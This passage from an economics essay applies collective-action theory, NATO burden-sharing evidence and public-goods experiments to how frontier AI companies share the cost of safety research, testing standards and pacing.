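In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Hirshleifer observed that economists usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, and he described two alternatives. On a low island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own land, water comes in over the lowest stretch, so the weakest contribution determines everyone's safety. When several antimissile batteries fire at a single incoming missile, one hit is enough, so the defense depends only on the best shot.

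Suppose the five companies contribute 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of effort to some safety measure. The table shows how much protection they all get and what changes if one of them contributes one more unit.

| | Sum | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Company 1 adds a unit | 31 | 11 | 2 |
| Company 3 adds a unit | 31 | 10 | 2 |
| Company 5 adds a unit | 31 | 10 | 3 |

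The amount of shared safety testing that AI companies can fund depends on their total contributions. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for expert staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A dollar from Meta would buy as much testing as a dollar from Google, so no particular company has to contribute as long as enough of them do.

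The discovery of a new alignment method depends on the best single effort. Once one company has found a reliable way to check whether a model is pursuing hidden goals, a second company that finds the same thing adds little. The company with the strongest researchers and enough computing power has to do the research and publish the result. But several capable companies may each wait for another to do it, as in the game of chicken described earlier.

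How well filters protect the public from dangerous requests depends on the company that makes the weakest effort. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try one model after another. If four companies block 99 percent of such requests and the fifth blocks half, a determined person will end up using the fifth company's model, and the other four gain little by improving their filters further. The least careful company has to improve its filter, provided its model is capable enough to help with a weapon. Security against theft works in much the same way, because a thief who wants a frontier model can target the company that protects its model worst.

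Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal amount of a collective good least when the weakest effort counts, more when contributions add up, and most when only the best effort counts. When the weakest effort counts, a member that cuts its contribution below everyone else's reduces the protection for the whole group, including itself, so it can't free ride. When only the best effort counts, everyone but one member can free ride.

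This is encouraging for AI only if the companies want similar amounts of safety. A company that doubts the danger, or has little to lose, will make little effort, and its low level of safety will be the level for all of them. The others might do better to help that company than to spend more on their own safety, for example by giving it their filters and the staff to install them. A filter is an inclusive good, since many companies can use it at once, and giving away such a good may be the cheapest way to provide a weakest-effort good.

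### When each company adds its own risk

Accidents with a company's own models don't fit any of the three types exactly. Suppose each of the five companies has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that would hurt them all, and these risks are independent. The chance that all five get through a year safely is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent.

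If one company removes its own risk entirely, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 percent. That company still faces about four-fifths of the danger it faced before, because its rivals create that share. If a second company does the same, 5.9 percent remains, and if four do, 2 percent remains. Each company lowers the chance by about two percentage points, so the reductions are nearly additive. One careless company can still cause a disaster, as Amodei warned, but the care taken by the other four makes a disaster less likely.

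The result changes if the risks are unequal. Suppose one company has a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other four have 1 percent each. The total chance of a disaster is 9.7 percent, about the same as before. It falls to 8.8 percent if one of the four safer companies removes its risk, and to 3.9 percent if the riskiest company does. The more the companies differ, the more this good resembles one whose level is set by the weakest effort.

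Independence is also a strong assumption, because the companies train their models in similar ways and may share blind spots. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw would cause a disaster at all five companies in the same 2 percent of years. The total risk would then be only 2 percent a year, but it would not fall until all five companies had fixed the flaw.

A company's care also reduces the total risk more when its rivals are careful. If each of four rivals has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a company that removes its own 2 percent risk lowers the total by 1.8 percentage points. If each rival's risk were 20 percent, the reduction would be only 0.8 points, because in many of the years when the company would have caused a disaster, a rival would have caused one anyway. A company that expects its rivals to be reckless therefore has less reason to be careful, even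 before it considers the business it would lose by being careful.

Good research isn't enough if other companies don't use it. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a company discovers a method that cuts the risk of any company that adopts it from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The total risk falls from 9.6 percent to 8.2 percent if only the discoverer adopts it, to 5.4 percent if three companies do, and to 2.5 percent if all five do. The discovery depends on the best single effort, but most of the benefit comes from adoption, which is closer to a sum of every company's efforts. Adoption can be expensive, for instance if the method makes a model slower or delays its release, so a company that can pay for the research alone may still be unable to get its rivals to use the result.

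### Whether pacing can survive a holdout

Suppose, unrealistically, that each company can remove its 2 percent risk by pacing. If four companies pace and the fifth races, the total risk falls from 9.6 percent to 2 percent, so the four get most of the safety they wanted without the fifth. But in the cartel example, a single holdout could take everything.

Whether the four should put up with the holdout depends on how much business it takes from them. If a disaster would cost each company 400, the lower risk is worth about 30 to each. If the holdout takes business worth 20 from each of the four, each is still about 10 better off than if all five had raced. If it takes 40, they would do better to race as well. Even in the first case, the four face the ordinary free-rider problem. Each has a reason to leave the agreement, because racing would add only about 8 to its expected loss from a disaster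 and might win back the 20 in business.

The prospects are worse if the danger depends on how capable the most advanced AI model is, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One racing company can then advance the frontier whatever the others do. The safety gained from pacing then depends on the company that slows down least, and if four companies slow down while the fifth races, the four lose business without getting much safety.

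Each assumption probably holds for some dangers. An attack by badly supervised AI agents, like the one on Hugging Face, could start at any company with capable models, so it is less likely if fewer companies are racing. A danger that appears only at a new level of capability will arrive when the first company reaches that level. The holdout's own risk may also rise if it attracts its rivals' customers and researchers and grows faster than its safety team can manage. In the example, that risk would have to rise from 2 percent to 9.6 percent to cancel the benefit of the other four companies' restraint.

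Olson's point about bargaining applies fully to dangers of the second sort. The company that worries least about a disaster has the strongest position, because it loses least if the talks fail. It could ask for a looser limit, cheap computing power or time to catch up before the agreement begins. Some of these requests would be reasonable, but a company has a strong incentive to understate how much it cares about the danger, and its rivals can't easily check.

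### The collaboration between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the companies were developing Hassabis's idea for a standards body. The proposed body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

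By late September the three companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

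A common testing standard is an inclusive good. Another company can adopt it without leaving less for the first three, and the results become easier to compare as more companies use it. The companies have described work on common rules, but they could share more than that. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists standard-setting alongside other forms of collaboration, such as exchanging alignment methods, testing one another's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, and pooling computing power for safety work.

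OpenAI and Anthropic have gone beyond standards at least once, by testing each other's models in a pilot that Felstead cites. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* indicates that they later came close to a deal for more such tests. Cross-testing is a better example of shared research than standards are, because each company may find problems that the other's staff have missed.

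The three companies have almost three-quarters of the five frontier companies' computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is probably enough to provide shared tests or discover a new method. It isn't enough for a measure that depends on the weakest effort, because Meta and SpaceXAI are outside the group. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, that the organisers don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations. The authority's standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and the organisers had not decided who could join.

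Meta's absence may be partly its own choice. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the other three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta does belong to an older and looser group, the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have an information-sharing arrangement, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

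Some outsiders think the safety work is a disguise, and complain mainly that the leading companies would write rules that protect them from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the companies' request to coordinate "a cartel by another name". Yildirim reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. A standards body could write such rules and still produce good tests, much as Olson's industries could both restrict output and lobby for a tariff. It would help if companies outside the group could use the tests freely and have a say in how they change.

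The companies disagree about antitrust law. Lehane saw no need for a waiver and noted that airlines already cooperate on safety. Amodei had asked the government to mediate or at least enable cooperation, through a standards body or waivers. They may have had different goods in mind, since Lehane was describing joint safety work and Amodei was also proposing limits on the pace of development. As Claims Journal describes it, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Companies that wanted to agree on a slower pace would still have to worry about the Sherman Act.

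## Whether the company with most at stake pays more than its share

Olson expected that when one member can provide a good for everybody, such as shared safety tests, the member with the largest stake would bear a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, while smaller members would pay little or nothing. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". If he was right, the amount of shared safety work across the industry could depend on what one company wants for itself.

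### How the largest member ends up with the bill

Suppose the five companies in the earlier example can buy any amount of safety research, and all five can use whatever any of them buys. The research's total value to the group is 100 times the square root of the number of units bought, and each unit costs 10. One unit is worth 100, four are worth 200 and 25 are worth 500, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

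If the group has q units, another one adds about 50/√q to its total gain. The group as a whole should keep buying until that falls to the unit cost of 10, which happens at 25 units. It would then gain 500 after spending 250.

But a company with share F receives only F × 50/√q from another unit, and it pays the full 10 if it buys that unit itself. Left alone, it would stop at

q = 25 × F².

Company 1, with 40 percent, would buy four units. Company 2, with 25 percent, would buy about 1.6 units if it were the only buyer. But once Company 1 has bought four, another unit is worth only about 6 to Company 2, so it buys none. The three smaller companies have even less reason to buy.

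| Company | Share | Units it would buy alone | Net gain when Company 1 buys four units | Net gain if all five split the cost of 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.00 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.56 | 50 | 62.50 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.56 | 30 | 37.50 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.36 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.16 | 16 | 20 |

Company 1 pays the whole cost and gets 40 percent of the benefit, so it ends up with less than Company 2, which pays nothing. The group also gets less than a sixth of the research it should have. Olson regretted the moral overtones of the word "exploitation", since the smaller members only decline to help the largest one. Company 1 is still 40 better off than it would be with no research.

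If the real companies' stakes were proportional to Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power, OpenAI would buy about two units, or 8 percent of the ideal amount, and Google DeepMind would buy nothing. If Google DeepMind were actually the larger of the two, it would pay for everything instead. When stakes are this close, a small difference determines which company pays, so each has another reason to understate its concern.

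Olson's remedy is to split the cost of every additional unit in the same proportions as the benefit. Company 1 would pay 4 of each 10, Company 2 would pay 2.50, and so on. All five would then want 25 units, and the last column of the table shows that each would be better off than when Company 1 pays alone. However, this rule determines only how much to buy, and Company 5 could still gain by leaving. If the other four kept to the rule, they would still buy about 21 units, and Company 5 would gain about 37 without paying, compared with 20 if it stayed.

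### Why the burden may be less lopsided

The calculation assumes that a company values its money the same no matter how much it has already spent. Olson corrected this in a footnote about income effects. A company that has paid a lot for research becomes more reluctant to give up the money it has left. Companies that get the research free are in effect richer, and may spend part of the saving on more research. Both effects shift some of the burden away from the largest member.

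How much they shift depends on how large a part of the budget the good takes up. Suppose two companies have 200 and 100 to spend, and each wants to put a tenth of its resources into shared safety, counting the other's safety spending as part of those resources. The larger company spends 20. The smaller one now has resources of 120 and wants 12 units of safety, but it already has 20, so it spends nothing. If each wanted to put in 60 percent instead, the larger would spend about 114 and the smaller about 14. In this example, the smaller company contributes only if the desired fraction is above one half. No frontier company spends close to half its budget on safety, so income effects probably do little to even out the burden in AI.

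Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, pointed out, however, that in an all-out war a country may not cut its own effort at all when its allies do more. Britain's war effort held up or grew between 1941 and 1944, even as the United States mobilised. A company that believed a catastrophe was close might likewise keep up its own safety work when a rival did more.

Contributors can also gain private benefits, such as easier recruitment. In the example with five companies, another unit of research after the first four is worth about 6 to Company 2 and 2 to Company 5. Company 2 would buy it if it also brought more than about 4 in private benefits, while Company 5 would need more than 8. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that distrust among allies may strengthen an alliance, because the allies may keep larger armies in case they ever fight each other. Similarly, AI companies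 that compete for a reputation for safety could do more shared safety work than companies on friendlier terms.

### Why the largest member can't easily threaten to stop

Company 1 could threaten to buy no research unless Company 2 contributes. Olson thought this threat would usually fail, because the member with the larger stake suffers more when there is less of the good. A small member also has less to give, so the large member gains little even if the threat works.

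The first of these reasons leaves out the money that Company 1 would save. If Company 1 could bind itself never to pay, Company 2 would buy its 1.6 units, and Company 1 would gain 50 for nothing. That is more than the 40 it gets by paying for four units. But Company 1 can't easily bind itself, because once Company 2 had bought 1.6 units, Company 1 would do better still by topping up the total to four, for a net gain of about 56. Company 2 can foresee this, and also that Company 1 will buy all four units if nobody else buys any, so it waits.

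Another reason, given by Olson and Zeckhauser, is that the United States could not credibly threaten to abandon its own defence to make its European allies spend more, because the savings would be of little use if the Soviet Union took advantage. A frontier AI company that cut its safety work to punish free riders would similarly risk a disaster it could not undo. Anthropic has made some of its commitments depend on its competitors, which is a milder version of the threat and more credible because it covers only the most expensive measures.

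### The original test on NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO, the military alliance between North American and European countries. Deterring a Soviet attack on one member would protect the rest at little extra cost. The theory predicts that if larger countries valued this protection more, they would spend a larger percentage of their national income on defence, not just more money.

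The two economists ranked 14 members by gross national product (GNP) in 1964 and by the percentage of it that each spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9 percent. Britain spent 7 percent, France 6.7, Denmark 3.3, and Luxembourg, the smallest economy, 1.7. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means they match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635, and differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

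With so few countries, a single one can change the result. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation rises to about 0.73. Leaving out the United States instead lowers it to about 0.36, which could easily be chance. The data are stronger evidence that the United States carried a heavy burden than that the burden grew steadily with size.

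Olson and Zeckhauser's best evidence came from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, which were funded under different rules from the rest of the budget. Members paid for them according to negotiated percentages, so each paid a fixed part of any addition. This arrangement is close to Olson's remedy, and under it the theory no longer predicts that the largest member will pay too much. In their figures, the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income in 1960. It accounted for about 74 percent of their military budgets but only 37 percent of the shared infrastructure. Relative to income, Norway paid about seven times as much for infrastructure as the United States did. The correlation between a country's income and the share of that income it spent on infrastructure was −0.54.

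The comparison is imperfect because the pipelines and depots were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, which gave European members private reasons to pay. Still, it is hard to explain by greater American generosity why the same governments shared one cost very unevenly and the other in nearly the opposite way.

Outside NATO the results were mixed. Larger countries did better at paying their assessed contributions to the United Nations in 1961, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members. For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.77 in 1960 but 0.44 in 1962, which was not quite significant with only 12 donors. Olson and Zeckhauser suspected that private benefits were important in foreign aid, since many donors gave mainly to their former colonies.

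### Why the pattern weakened and returned

The relationship has not held consistently since. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no evidence between 1999 and 2009 that rich allies were paying more than their share and poor ones less, but found the first signs of it in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence of it for 2011–2017.

One explanation is that the good changed. Nuclear deterrence protects every ally at once, but in 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the places where they are stationed. A country that wants its territory defended then has to pay for more of the defence itself. The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors developed this argument over several decades. Kim and Sandler thought that Russian nationalism and international terrorism had since spread the benefits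 of defence spending more widely, which would help explain why the old pattern came back.

Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, objected that a correlation between countries' size and their defence spending can't show whether smaller allies are free riding. The United States has troops and interests all over the world, so it would probably spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if no ally were free riding.

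They instead measured how strongly the growth of each smaller ally's spending from 1956 to 1988 responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending when that was faster. An ally that raised its spending by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent of American growth and by 0.3 percent for each extra 1 percent of Soviet growth would have a total of 0.7. They counted any ally with a total below 1 as a free rider. The vast majority of smaller allies were free riders, but the smallest did not free ride more than the rest. Location predicted free riding better than size did. With Portugal left out as an outlier, allies close to the Soviet bloc did less free riding, and allies whose capitals were far from Moscow did more.

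NATO may also be unusual. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's combined economy were free riding.

Recent spending fits the idea that location matters. The United States accounted for 59 percent of NATO's spending in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW, but Poland, the Baltic states, Denmark and Norway all spent a larger share of their national income. For 2026, Lithuania expected to spend 5.33 percent, compared with 3.17 percent for the United States and 2.69 percent for Germany, according to Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026). Lithuania is small enough that it could in principle leave defense to its allies, but it borders Russia and can't be sure how quickly they would come.

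These results support Olson's argument that members of a small group often leave part of the cost to the one with the most at stake. They give less support to the other half of his argument, because ranking the remaining members by size doesn't reliably predict which of them will pay more.

### What counts as size for an AI company

Olson used "size" to mean a member's stake in the good, which can include moral concern as well as money. Olson and Zeckhauser stated that if two allies had equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy would pay more than its share. A small company with frightened founders could therefore count as the largest member of the group.

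This flexibility makes the theory easy to misuse. Someone might see that Anthropic does a lot of safety work, conclude that it must have the most at stake, and then cite the same work as proof that the member with the most at stake contributes the most. No evidence could contradict that argument. Distance from Moscow was useful in the NATO study because one can measure it without looking at defence budgets. A test on AI companies likewise needs a measure of what each company has at stake that doesn't depend on how much safety work it does.

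The obvious measures of a company's stake, such as computing power and revenue, rank the companies differently. If the stake is moral, it depends on how much a company's leaders worry about catastrophe, and one would have to judge that from what they said before their companies spent anything.

Olson's prediction is also about proportions. Suppose a company worth 1,000 spends 10 on shared safety work and a company worth 100 spends 2. The larger company spends five times as much, but the smaller one spends twice as large a fraction of its value. If value is a fair measure of stake, the smaller company is paying more than its share, which is the opposite of what Olson predicted.

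### What the safety grades show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the institute's summer 2025 scores for existential safety, which measure how well each company was preparing for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute looked at each company's strategy, internal monitoring and controls, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. No company scored higher than 1.0, which is a D.

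| Company | Existential safety score, summer 2025 | Part of the five companies' compute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.00 | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 0.67 | 28% |
| Meta | 0.33 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.23 | 10% |

The two companies with the least computing power have the lowest scores, as Olson's theory would suggest if computing power measured stake. But among the other three, scores fall as computing power rises. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.6, and with five companies, chance alone would produce one at least that high about one time in six. The correlation would meet the standard Olson and Zeckhauser used only if the rankings were identical or differed by a single swap between neighbours.

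Revenue correlates less closely with the safety scores. When the companies are ranked by total 2025 revenue, including all of Google's and Meta's businesses, the correlation is only about 0.3. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic earned much less than OpenAI but already had the higher safety score, so its lead in safety can't be a result of its later lead in revenue. Its safety lead could even have contributed to its revenue lead, if a reputation for safety helped it win business customers.

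A company's capability isn't a good guide to its score either. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) both scored zero, although by 2026 Z.ai was only about half a year behind the leaders on the cyber index. But a grader who relies on what companies publish may miss things that Chinese developers do for their own regulators.

Declared concern explains Anthropic's first place well, since its leaders have made the danger of AI central to the company from the start. It does not explain why xAI has the lowest score of the five. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has warned about AI for more than a decade, and that same year he signed the Future of Life Institute's own open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Concern may still matter, but a leader's public statements are a poor measure of how much a company will give up.

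Overall, the scores fit a loose version of Olson's view, in which the three companies with the most computing power do more than the other two, but they don't support the precise version, in which the company with the largest measurable stake does the most.

### What the grades leave out

Anthropic's score is about 50 percent higher than OpenAI's, but the scores don't measure burden, so Anthropic didn't necessarily spend 50 percent more or give up a larger share of its profits. The scores also combine technical research with internal monitoring, and Olson's argument about the largest member applies much better to the research than to the monitoring.

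Outsiders can grade only what they can see, so the scores probably favour companies that publish a lot. They also came before OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training and admitted outside evaluators in 2026. Those steps would probably widen the gap between the leading companies and the two at the bottom, but they could change the order at the top.

Counts of safety staff may not be comparable, because companies can define safety work differently. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might count as a safety researcher at one company and a product engineer at another. Security work is even harder to classify, since protecting a model's weights both prevents misuse and protects the company's most valuable property. Counting published papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major one.

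Computing power might be the best common unit for comparing what companies contribute to safety, because every frontier company is short of it and whatever goes to safety research can't be used to improve products. Anthropic's published figures on how it divides its computing power are a start. They would be much more informative if its rivals published the same breakdown and an outside evaluator checked that all of them used the same definition of safety.

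### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Contributions to a shared fund should be easier to compare. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In October 2023, the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund to support independent researchers, with more than $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists. The announcement gave only a joint total, so it doesn't show whether the largest company paid the most.

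The fund resembles NATO's shared infrastructure more than its members' armies. Each member makes a small contribution to a common pool and gets some credit for joining. Olson and Zeckhauser found that smaller members may pay more than their share in such cases. If the four founders had contributed equal amounts, for instance, the cost would have been a far greater burden for Anthropic, then a young company with little revenue, than for Google or Microsoft.

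This is weak evidence either way, because ten million dollars is only about a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. A group that shares a small cost fairly may still leave large ones to the member with the most at stake. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, so it can use research that the fund supports without having paid for it, but it saves only a trivial amount.

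A larger fund would be a better test, and the proposed standards authority might provide one if companies paid for it by formula. If each company paid a fixed percentage of every additional dollar the authority cost, none could lower its bill by pretending to care less. But the companies would first have to agree on the percentages, and those that want the authority most would be in the weakest bargaining position.

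### Watching how companies respond to one another

Plümper and Neumayer's approach suggests a way to look for free riding without knowing any company's stake, which is to check whether rivals do less, the same, or more when one company does more for safety. If each company looks only at its immediate interest, the rivals should cut back. If the companies expect to keep bargaining with one another, the rivals may also do more, but their increase should be smaller than the first company's. Plümper and Neumayer credit this distinction to Palmer's earlier work on alliances.

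Several companies followed Anthropic's example and adopted safety frameworks after 2023 instead of leaving the work to it, which looks like the more cooperative pattern. But writing a framework is easy compared with obeying one, and the companies were also reacting to the same rapid progress and political pressure, much as NATO's members were all reacting to the Soviet Union. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face gave every frontier company a reason to be more careful in 2026, so safety work could have increased everywhere even if some companies were leaving most of it to others.

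Anthropic's current delay in pretraining is a somewhat clearer case because no particular incident prompted it. If its rivals sped up during those weeks, that would be a sign of free riding, though they might only be trying to win customers during the delay. If a rival cut its own safety research in that time, that would be stronger evidence, because the cuts would save money without directly winning customers.

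## Whether smaller groups cooperate better

Having only about five frontier companies is good news if small groups cooperate better, as Olson argued. He held that as a group grows, it falls further short of the ideal amount of a collective good and also gets less of the good in total. But a group can fall further short of the ideal without getting less. If a town doubles in size and its flood wall stays the same height, residents are as well protected as before, even though the larger town could have afforded a much better wall.

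### How newcomers change what the largest company buys

Suppose more companies join the five in the earlier example, in which Company 1 buys four units of safety research and the others buy none. Company 1 still has the largest stake, but its share of the group's total gain falls from 40 percent to 20. How much research it buys now depends on why its share fell.

The newcomers may divide the same total gain among more companies. Each unit of research is then worth half as much to Company 1, which cuts its purchase from four units to one. Or the newcomers may bring gains of their own, because they too have businesses that a disaster would hurt. The total gain then doubles, but each unit is worth as much to Company 1 as before, so it still buys four.

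| | Original five | Newcomers divide a fixed gain | Newcomers bring their own gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1's share | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Units Company 1 buys | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Best quantity for the group | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Part of the best quantity provided | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Company 1's net gain | 40 | 10 | 40 |

Either way, the enlarged group has only 4 percent of the research it should have. But the amount of research falls only when the total gain is fixed. Protection from an AI disaster is mostly an inclusive good, so the total gain grows as newcomers join. Leaving aside any new risks that the newcomers create, a larger group would fall further short of the research it should have, but it would be no less safe.

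Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, similarly found that total provision rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones. When newcomers take some of the benefit, members have less reason to contribute, which Chamberlin called a congestion effect. The income effect works the other way, since a company cuts its own contribution to safety by less than the others add.

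This effect is again small for a good that takes up little of the budget. Suppose identical companies each have a budget of 100, and each wants total safety spending to equal a tenth of the sum of its own budget and its rivals' safety spending. Five companies would spend about 2.2 each, or 10.9 in total, and ten would spend about 1.1 each, or 11.0 in total. If the share were 60 percent instead of a tenth, going from five companies to ten would raise the total from about 115 to 130.

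Chamberlin's model leaves out the cost of setting up an organisation and has each member decide as if the others won't react. It is therefore a better guide to research budgets than to an agreement on pacing, where each company's decision depends on how it expects its rivals to respond.

### When costs rise steeply

In 2001 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray argued that larger groups need not do worse even when the benefit is fixed. They studied groups competing for a prize, such as lobbies seeking a favour from the government, and considered how fast a member's costs rise with its effort. If costs rise at least as fast as the square of effort, a larger group is at least as effective as a smaller one, even if its members have to divide the whole prize. If costs rise more slowly, a larger group can still be more effective if all its members can enjoy enough of the prize in full.

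A simpler example without a rival group shows why. Suppose each unit of effort brings a group a benefit of 100, which its members split equally. Each member keeps working until the burden of another unit equals its share of the 100.

| Cost to a member of x units of effort | Total effort of five members | Total effort of ten members |
|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 889 | 444 |
| x² | 50 | 50 |
| x³ | 12.9 | 18.3 |

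When a group has twice as many members, each has half as much to gain from a unit of effort. If costs rise gently with effort, members cut their effort by much more than half, so the larger group does less in total. If costs rise steeply, they cut it by less than half, so the larger group does more.

In the example with Company 1, every unit of research costs 10. But real safety teams may run short of experienced researchers or good ideas, in which case doubling a company's research would more than double its cost. Dividing the work among more companies would then help, though less so if they all recruited from the same few hundred people, because each new company would make them more expensive for all the others to hire.

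### The smallest subgroup that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Russell Hardin suggested looking instead at the smallest number of members who would gain by providing the good together, even if everyone else contributed nothing. This number is usually written k, and in a privileged group it is one.

Suppose a measure costs 30 and is worth 20 to each company. Any two companies can pay for it and gain 10 between them, so k, the number of companies needed, is two whether the group has five companies, ten or a hundred. It rises with the size of the group only if the companies have to divide a fixed gain, as in the earlier calculation, where it rose from two to four to thirty-one.

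If Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are a fair guide to the companies' stakes, k for the real companies is at most three for any measure that costs up to about 74 percent of its combined value to the five. That makes the standards authority planned by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic look more practical than a five-company agreement.

A low k doesn't guarantee success. Five equal companies form ten pairs that could pay for the measure, so each company can hope that two others will do it. Ten companies form 45 pairs. A group may find it easier to settle who should pay when one subgroup is the obvious candidate, for example because its members are much larger than the rest.

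If the danger depends on the most capable model anywhere, pacing may require nearly every company in the group to cooperate. A large group is then at a disadvantage, because each additional company is another whose agreement the others need.

### Experiments with a shared fund

Economists have tested the effect of group size by giving people money to keep or share. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), Isaac and Walker used groups of four and ten. Each player divided tokens between a private account, which paid only that player, and a group account, which paid everyone in the group. A token in the group account earned each member either 30% or 75% of what it would have earned its owner in the private account. Each player therefore earned most by keeping every token, but the group as a whole earned most if everyone contributed all their tokens.

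*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) later tabulated the average contributions. At the lower return, groups of four gave 13 percent of their tokens and groups of ten gave 29 percent. At the higher return, the figures were 50 and 46 percent, too close to count as a difference. So a larger group didn't by itself make people less generous.

In the same figures, contributions fell when a fixed total benefit was divided among more people. A token that pays 0.75 to each of four people creates a total benefit of 3, and so does a token that pays 0.30 to each of ten, but contributions were 50 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second. This is the part of Olson's argument that the experiment supports, and it matches what Company 1 does in the example when newcomers divide a fixed gain.

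A group of ten is still small, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They ran 87 experiments, with places for 1,908 people. Each player had 50 tokens in every round, and most experiments had ten rounds. To make such large groups feasible, they mostly rewarded students with extra credit towards a course grade and let each round last several days. The table also shows the smallest number of players who would gain if they all gave their tokens, even if nobody else gave any.

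| Return to each member per token | Players in the group | Smallest subgroup that gains | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 4 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 4 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 40 | 4 | 44% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 2 | 38% |

At the lower return, groups of 40 and 100 contributed about twice as much as groups of four. Contributors gain at that return only if at least four players contribute, which is every member of a group of four but only a tenth of a group of 40. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributors needed 34 players to contribute before they gained, and contributions fell to the low levels seen in groups of four.

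Isaac and colleagues offered a similar explanation. They calculated how much the other players must give, on average, before someone who contributes a token breaks even. At a return of 0.30, the others must each give about 78 percent of a token in a group of four and 6 percent in a group of 40. This measure predicted contributions fairly well when they pooled all the groups, but it doesn't explain why size made no difference at the higher return.

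One weakness of the method is that a student who forgot to log in counted as having given nothing. In groups of 100, between 35 and 45 percent of players missed each of the last five rounds. But this would make large groups look less cooperative than they were. Isaac and colleagues also ran three experiments with 40 people for cash, and those groups gave even more.

These experiments are a reasonable model of AI companies that share safety research or pay into a common fund, because a contribution helps every member and newcomers don't use it up. They are a poor model of pacing, because players who gave tokens didn't also lose customers to the players who kept theirs.

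### Where small groups do have an advantage

Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that earlier economists had missed the advantage of small groups because they rarely studied groups of fewer than four. They had 364 students at the University of Nottingham play the same kind of game for ten rounds with the same partners. After each round, everyone saw what each member of their group had given.

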